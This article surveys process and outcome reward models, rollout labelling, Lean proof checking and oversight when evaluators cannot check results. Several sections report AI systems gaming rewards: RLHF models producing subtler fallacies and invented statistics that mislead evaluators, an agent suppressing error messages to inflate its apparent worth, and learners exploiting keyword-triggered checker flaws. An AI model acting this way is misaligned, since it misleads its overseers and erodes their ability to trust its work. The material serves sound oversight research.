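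The last objection also applies to ORMs, and DeepSeek used neither kind of learned reward model for reasoning tasks. It was therefore choosing a fixed rule over a learned model as much as it was choosing feedback on outcomes over feedback on reasoning steps. For qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness, DeepSeek still used reward models, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

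Lightman and colleagues' success with a PRM is consistent with this, because they used it for best-of-N selection. That method uses a reward model to choose between solutions from an unchanged model, whereas RL changes the model to produce whatever scores well. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that as training changes a model's output, the reward model scores text that is less and less like the data it was trained on.

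### Step rewards still help under supervision

*VeriGate* shows that training on learned step scores can go badly. It multiplied a PRM's step scores together, as Lightman and colleagues had done, but used the product as the reward for RL. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way scored 14.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% after training on checked answers. During training on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. A different PRM gave the same model's solutions an average score of 0.03, against 0.51 from the PRM used in training. Step scores did much less damage to a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 61.0% with them and 61.7% with checked answers.

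With outcome rewards, the model learns nothing from a question if all the solutions in a group are wrong, because their advantages are all zero. Step scores can fix this. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time. For the smaller model in *VeriGate*, every sampled solution was wrong on 45.6% of MATH training problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

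The researchers therefore used step scores only for groups in which every answer was wrong, and compared solutions with each other instead of rewarding high scores in themselves. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 39.8% to 41.6% on MATH and from 15.1% to 27.7% on a set of competition problems. The MATH gain is modest, given that another variant of outcome-only training reached 44.4%. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concluded that PRM scores can reward fluent but wrong solutions and work best as relative signals tied to outcomes.

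*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a more favourable result for step rewards, from training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when trained on step rewards alone, compared with 53.8% when trained on outcome rewards alone. Most mixtures of the two scored in between, but one with 90% of the weight on outcomes scored 49.3%.

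A program compared the steps with a reference solution, so the model had no learned judge to exploit, but its reasoning did not clearly improve. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of solutions from the model trained on step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards and 60% for a mixture that put 90% of the weight on steps. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports more valid steps under step rewards alone. The solutions were also longer and sometimes repeated steps, perhaps because the reward counted matching calculations without checking whether they formed an argument. Like the human labels, this reward is available only to an overseer who already has the solution.

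### Proofs that need no expert reader

An overseer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof without understanding any of them by using a program called a proof assistant. The program accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean, the most widely adopted proof assistant, as a way to relieve a bottleneck in mathematics, where researchers have to trust results because none of them can personally check every one.

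One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. If $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, then $a + b = 2(m + n)$, which is even. For Lean to accept this proof, the author has to write it in Lean's formal language and justify each step. If the author wrote $2(m - n)$ by mistake, Lean would reject the line. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that users have to trust only a small part of the program, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

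A proof can be verified even if nobody involved fully understands it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a proof he had worked on for much of the previous year and still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections.

AI systems can now write the formal proofs too. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate program checks each step. It has produced complete proofs of some open research problems in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved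 ten open problems*.

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so training on its verdicts doesn't reward a right result reached by wrong reasoning. But it doesn't replace all of a labeller's judgement. It also accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, so it can't distinguish between the positive and neutral steps in PRM800K. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement usually takes much less reading than checking the proof, but it still requires knowledge of the subject.

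Mistakes in AI-written mathematics can still reach readers. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. A proof checker catches a sign error in a correctly formalised argument, but it cannot check one written only in prose.

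*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a formal proof checker, to produce step labels in large numbers, then trains a model on them to judge proofs written in natural language. Unlike earlier PRMs, which mostly learned from human annotators or from whether sampled continuations reached the right answer, this one can learn from proofs that have no final answer. But its judgments are still predictions by a learned model, so a system trained to score well with it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

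## Can step labels be made without anyone who can judge the steps?

Developers can make step labels without anyone who can judge the steps, but they need another source of information about correctness. Most methods use answers that a program can check, while others use a stronger model or a model's own consistency. Labels made from answers measure how useful a step is for reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Proofs written in prose have no final answer to check. DeepSeek trained a model judge that could eventually label new proofs by itself, but the judge first had to learn from mathematicians' scores.

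### Scoring a step by what follows it

The most common method replaces the overseer with an answer key. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they gave a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it finish the solution eight times. A program then compared the final answer of each continuation, called a rollout, with the key. The label can be soft, which is the share of rollouts that end correctly, or hard, which is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

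Suppose a problem asks for the cost of seven tickets at $8 each plus a $5 fee, and a solution begins with "7 × 8 = 54". In six of eight rollouts the model recalculates the product and answers $61, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75. In another problem, a solution correctly reduces a geometry question to a difficult equation, but the model solves the equation in only two of eight rollouts, so the correct step gets 0.25. A cut-off at one half would mark the wrong step as correct and the correct step as wrong, and hard labels would mark both as correct.

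The soft labels are still reasonable estimates of the model's chance of success from each point. This chance is the value of the partial solution under the model's policy, so it depends on the model as well as on the step. A stronger model might solve the equation every time, which would raise the second label to 1.

More rollouts make soft labels more precise but can make hard labels worse. If a model recovers from a mistake 5% of the time, the probability that the mistake gets a hard label of "correct" after $N$ rollouts is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, hard labels were right for 86% of them with four rollouts, and accuracy fell as the number of rollouts grew. The labels were also noticeably worse when the model completing the solutions had not seen those problems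 in training.

Despite the noise, the labels were useful. When a 67-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, a PRM trained on rollout labels picked a right answer for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. As a reward for RL, the PRM's step scores raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an ORM. But after RL had improved the model, the PRM was slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing among the model's solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model.

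Labelling steps with rollouts takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 of them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it searches only for the first error. In a wrong solution with 16 steps, it can start rollouts after the eighth step. If some succeed, it searches the second half next, and if none do, it searches the first half. This locates the error in four tests instead of up to 16. The search assumes that rollouts stop succeeding at the first error, which is not true of the ticket problem.

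A rollout label is a hindsight judgement based on simulated consequences, so using it as approval can bring back the reward hacking that judging single steps was meant to prevent.

### How well the labels locate errors

To find out whether a model can tell where a solution goes wrong, researchers often use *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which annotators marked the first error, if there was one. The solutions come from four collections of problems, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The benchmark's score, F1, combines the accuracy $a$ on solutions with an error and the accuracy $b$ on solutions without one:

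$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts every solution has $a = 0$ and therefore scores 0, however many of the solutions are sound.

Annotators found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, and this share rose with the difficulty of the problems, to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

A team at Alibaba compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that read each step. The third source was the human labels in PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set and measured its F1 score:

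| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and an answer key | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A stronger model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels worked best on the easiest problems and worst on the hardest. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on these labels found the first error in only 12.7% of faulty solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones. One would expect this if a model often recovers from mistakes and often fails after correct steps. The human labels generalised best, although they covered only MATH problems. These scores measure the labels indirectly, through the PRMs trained on them.

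The ranking reversed when the PRMs had to choose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on rollouts picked right answers 65.9% of the time on average, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. None of them beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-eight selection is a poor test of whether a PRM can judge steps, because it checks only final answers and so penalises a PRM for rejecting a faulty solution that happens to end correctly. On the benchmark's solutions with faulty steps but correct answers, a PRM trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* data located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

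The team then kept only the solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data survived, and at least one of the two methods must have been wrong on the rest. Training on the agreed labels worked much better than training on all the rollout labels, and about as well as training on all the judge's labels. With more data, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered labels scored 73.5, well above the one trained on human labels. The filter helps because rollouts and the judge tend to fail for different reasons.

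*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that step annotations mattered particularly for locating errors, and that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

### Rewarding progress instead of promise

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success can be a bad reward if a learner adds it up over steps. Suppose the diabetes adviser makes two decisions. Drug A controls the disease in 80% of patients whatever the adviser does next. Drug B controls it in every patient if the adviser then orders blood tests, and in none otherwise. The current policy always starts with drug A. If it started with drug B, it would order the tests only 30% of the time.

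| | Chance of success after first decision | Chance of success after second decision | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| **Drug B, then tests** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2 |

Drug B with tests is the best plan, but a learner that adds up the chances of success at each step would choose drug A, because the sum counts a high early chance again at every later step. Advantages count only the changes in that chance, so they add up to the improvement in the final result.

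This works for the advantages of any policy $\mu$, even a poor one. Jia and colleagues base their proof on a standard identity, which for undiscounted totals is

$$J(\pi) = J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy $\pi$ with the highest total advantage also has the highest average outcome. They also proved that no such guarantee exists for value. In one task they constructed, the policy that maximises the sum of values scores at least a third of a point below the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee for advantages holds only if the learner adds them up. A myopic learner would still reject drug B because its first score is −0.5.

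Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, turned this idea into a training method. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, and combine that score with the outcome reward. They measure the chance with rollouts from a separate model, the prover. Rollouts from the learner itself would add nothing, because RL on outcomes already reinforces steps by how much they change the learner's own chance of success.

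The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that nearly always fails gives every step a score near zero, and so does one that nearly always succeeds. A prover can be made stronger by letting the learner try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt, which raises a success rate of $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose the learner succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 20% after another. With four attempts, the rates become 19% and 59%, so the gap grows from 15 to 40 percentage points. With 100 attempts, both rates exceed 99% and the gap almost disappears. In the experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

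Models trained by RL with progress rewards were over 7% more accurate than models trained with an ORM alone, and reached the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the training. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded steps with the chance of success under a strong prover, the learner produced nothing but rephrasings of the question. A strong prover can solve the problem after any rephrasing, so each one scored highly, whereas a progress reward would have given each about zero.

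Progress rewards still get their knowledge from an answer key. If a faulty shortcut makes the right answer more likely, it counts as progress.

### Step scores from labels on whole solutions

Some methods avoid separate rollouts. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, is equivalent under mild assumptions to a method with rollout-style step rewards whenever sampled solutions share an opening. This is true even though GRPO appears to give every word of a solution the same credit. If four solutions begin identically and three are right, their combined updates to the shared words have the same effect as giving the opening a reward of 0.75. The solutions serve as one another's rollouts, but where they don't overlap, the model learns only from the outcome.

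An implicit PRM extracts step scores from a model trained only to predict outcomes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. They train the other, $\pi_\theta$, so that this score for a whole solution $y$ predicts whether its answer is right:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

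The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step, and that term is the step's score. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in their experiments, a step that is 20 times as likely under the trained copy as under the fixed one scores $0.05 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.15$, and a step that is a tenth as likely scores about −0.12.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is a kind of average of the rewards the model would give possible completions. It lies between their mean, which corresponds to a soft label, and their maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. However, the model itself predicts these rewards, and the result would hold even for an untrained copy. The result ensures that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for whole solutions, but not that either is correct.

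Implicit PRMs were better at choosing solutions than the researchers' own version of *Math-Shepherd*, which took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. Adding step labels from rollouts did not improve them further. But this test again checks only final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on *ProcessBench*, where an implicit PRM trained on 197,000 solutions scored only 41.5.

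The same study, from September 2026, found a much better way to use outcome labels, called TIPS. A model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, whatever labels it gave the steps. Checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so training tends to reinforce careful checking. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on *ProcessBench* from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every other trained PRM in the comparison.

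The written thoughts were essential. In a test with a similar model, training raised the step-checking score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, and by 0.7 when it gave only labels. The method also seems to rely on knowledge the model already has. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 60.3, compared with 56.5 for the older PRM trained on human labels. A weaker model's step-checking improved and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. Its outcome predictions improved meanwhile, so anyone checking only those would have missed the decline.

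The gains were smaller and less consistent for agents that search the web, use software tools or deal with customers. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by an average of 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for the three models tested. For one model, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points on one set of tasks to a gain of 17.2 on another. The researchers attribute this to omissions, which often cause agents to fail. If an agent never checks a customer's booking before cancelling it, or stops searching too early, every step it did take may look acceptable. Knowing that the task failed then does little to identify a faulty step, whereas a wrong answer in mathematics usually comes from an identifiable step.

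### Labels from a model's own consistency

*Math-Shepherd*, progress rewards, implicit PRMs and TIPS all need to know which outcomes are right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes that requirement too, and relies on what a language model already considers plausible. The researchers insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that the model gives to each sign. The plausibility of a first error at step $j$ is

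$$p^-_j \prod_{t<j} p^+_t$$

where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Suppose that a three-step solution gets plus signs with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. An error at the second step then has a plausibility of $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, while a solution without errors has $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.22$.

The method scores several solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones act as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to propose the error positions that make the whole set most plausible. Giving every solution the same label can also score very high, because the labels are consistent with each other, so the researchers had to correct for this.

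The model's average F1 on *ProcessBench* was 37 when it scored each solution separately, and rose to 48 after training. The best supervised PRMs scored higher, but the unsupervised PRM matched several of them at choosing among eight solutions.

The unsupervised PRM also did surprisingly well as a reward for RL. With rewards from a PRM trained on human labels, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began to exploit its reward within 50 training iterations. With the unsupervised PRM, the model showed no sign of this during training and solved 82.9% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 80.1% after training on checked answers. But a general-purpose model of the same size eventually exploited both PRMs. The researchers have not fully explained the difference.

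No overseer judged these steps or answers, but the knowledge behind them came from the original model's training text. Like the overseers who shared a textbook, the model can therefore make the same mistake consistently. The method is most promising in subjects that models already know well, though its results are hardest to check when people don't know the subject well themselves.

### Judges that learn from experts first

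Rollouts cannot label the steps of a proof in prose, because it has no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to judge such proofs without a reference solution. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The judge had to describe any problems it found and then give a score $s'$. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' score.

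This reward did not penalize a judge that correctly gave a bad proof 0 but invented the flaw, just as a reward for right answers does not penalize faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the judge's critiques as well, and trained a second judge on those ratings. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating of its critique. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but those ratings came from the second judge, which also helped set the reward.

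The researchers used the judge to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof and accurately described its flaws could receive 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would receive nothing.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling:

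1. The judge writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. If a critique reports a flaw, the judge reviews that critique several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded.

This procedure relies on confirming a flaw being easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labels entirely. The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own judge.

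Repeated critiques help with flaws that the judge sometimes notices. If it catches a flaw 10% of the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent critiques will catch it. If it never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, the proof will get a score of 1, and the next version of the judge will learn to accept similar proofs. Shao and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the automatic labels with experts' judgements. The two agreed well, but the comparison was possible only because experts could still judge the proofs.

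## What happens when overseers score results they cannot check?

When overseers score results they cannot check, training rewards whatever looks right to them, so a learner can raise its scores without doing better work. The harm depends on the kind of mistake the overseers make. Training still works with a fair amount of random error, and often when overseers reject good work. But if the learner finds a reliable way to get bad work accepted, its performance can stall or collapse.

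OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot was trained on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand in front of them, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The same method taught another simulated robot to do a backflip, which anyone can judge by eye, from about 900 human choices.

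The white lines worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the evaluators were missing. Flaws in a long argument or a complicated program may be much harder to notice.

### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has a similar effect on language models. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

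In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 problems, and no evaluator saw the same one twice. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

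The models were trained with three rewards. For the passages, one reward model learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Another learned from earlier evaluators' judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

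| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

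Correctness barely changed. The evaluators were only slightly better than chance on the passages before training, and they did worse than chance after the model was trained on task-specific judgements. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

After RLHF, the wrong outputs no longer contained the usual signs of a mistake. The evaluators kept trying to find errors. They used the full three minutes on the passages, spent slightly longer on the programs than they had on those written before RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

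Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or included quoted evidence unrelated to their conclusion. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

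The programs changed in a similar way after RLHF. Earlier programs often contained errors that programmers know to look for, such as reading past the end of a list, and typically failed the evaluator's first test. Later, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on testing than on reading. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

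Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. In a smaller human study on 160 of the problems, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the passage task. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the learner. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The learner therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise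 it, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score.

When they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the two passage experiments and did not repeat the human study. They also restored the passages for the learner and the reward model together, so the result doesn't show which of the two needed them more.

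Wen's team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that people with little time can't check a long passage either, and that cutting text is common in RL software. The critics consider these features bugs, partly because the original paper didn't mention them. In programming, the critics found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

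The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The original passage experiment is still informative about overseers who cannot check answers, because its reward models could not check them either. The experiment can't show how often real overseers are as badly informed.

The study also provides little evidence about overseers with more time or expertise. Its models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators gave only a verdict and a confidence level after three or ten minutes. A specialist with a full day might catch most of these errors, but a much stronger model might make errors the specialist would miss. Wen and colleagues call for more research on assistance for evaluators.

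### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, an agent knows everything that happened, but the evaluator sees only some of it, such as a log file. The evaluator considers what might have produced the log and judges the agent by the average worth of those possibilities. If a trajectory $\tau$ produces the log $o$, its apparent worth is

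$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\, G(\tau')$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the true worth of a possible trajectory and $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives it after reading the log. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent worth.

In one example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can then try to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver, for a total of 1 point, or hid a failed installation, for a total of −5.

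Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and the evaluator considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator scores it at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore raises the evaluator's score for a failure by 2 points while lowering its true value by 1.

Now suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would score that at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 points. The agent scores better by trying to install CUDA with the errors visible, even though the installation will probably fail.

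| Plan | True worth (50% chance of success) | Apparent worth | True worth (10% chance of success) | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it more on average. In the second failure, which they call overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the agent less than it would under the best policy, but the agent does worse work. An example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

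They proved that if the log depends only on what happened, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that, on average,

$$\text{apparent worth} = \text{true worth} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

A policy with lower true worth can look better only if the evaluator overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

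Greater suspicion doesn't necessarily help. In the CUDA example, hiding errors stops benefiting the agent once the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. But the same suspicion leads the agent to make the pointless installation attempt when success is unlikely.

### Can the learner allow for what the evaluator missed?

If developers know what the evaluator saw and how the evaluator interpreted it, they can look for rewards that explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. If only one set of rewards fits the choices, this recovers the true value of each trajectory, apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions.

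Another of Lang and colleagues' examples meets this condition. An agent installs Python and can then install an add-on called NumPy, which leaves no message if it succeeds. A log that mentions only Python could therefore mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. The learner can separate the two possibilities in three steps:

1. It compares a visible failure without Python with doing nothing, which reveals the cost of a failure.
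2. It takes the worth of installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy, and removes the cost of the failure. This gives the worth of Python alone.
3. The apparent worth of the ambiguous log is an average of Python alone and Python with NumPy. Since the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs and the worth of Python alone, it can calculate the worth of both together.

The CUDA example doesn't meet the condition, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, we can infer only their average reward from the evaluator's choices. A reward of 10 for both cases fits those choices as well as a reward of 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. A learner that settled on the second pair of rewards would suppress errors. More comparisons of the same logs would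 not help, because they all depend on the same average.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF learned the wrong policy. It produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one success to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. The simulated evaluator's beliefs were known, but real evaluators' beliefs differ and are hard to specify. The researchers also proved that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors when the feedback isn't ambiguous. When it is ambiguous, the evaluator has to see more of what happened, as with the white lines. Someone who rates a shopping assistant before trying the product is missing the same kind of information.

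### How random mistakes affect training

Developers often use a program or another model to check answers, but these checkers also make mistakes, accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that their pattern matters more than their frequency.

Suppose a checker randomly accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$, so the advantage of being right is

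$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If overseers accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 30% of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is 0.5 instead of 1. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. If the difference is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

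Training can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

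### Mistakes that a learner can exploit

Systematic mistakes depend on some feature of the answer, so a learner can discover what triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared them with random mistakes by training two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They deliberately added errors to a perfect checker, then measured how often each trained model gave the right answer:

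| Checker's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

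A learner can get around many systematic false rejections by changing how it presents a correct answer. When the checker rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. But a learner can't get around a checker that rejects every answer on some subject, because it gets no useful signal there.

Systematic false acceptances are more dangerous because training rewards the learner for producing more of them. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it accepted nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step. All attempts at a question then tended to earn the same reward, so the rewards provided little signal for improving the model's accuracy.

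The two keywords had different effects because the model could write "Certainly" and then solve the problem normally, while rewarding "python" taught it to write code that it could not run and make up the output. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training was unaffected, since it never received the reward.

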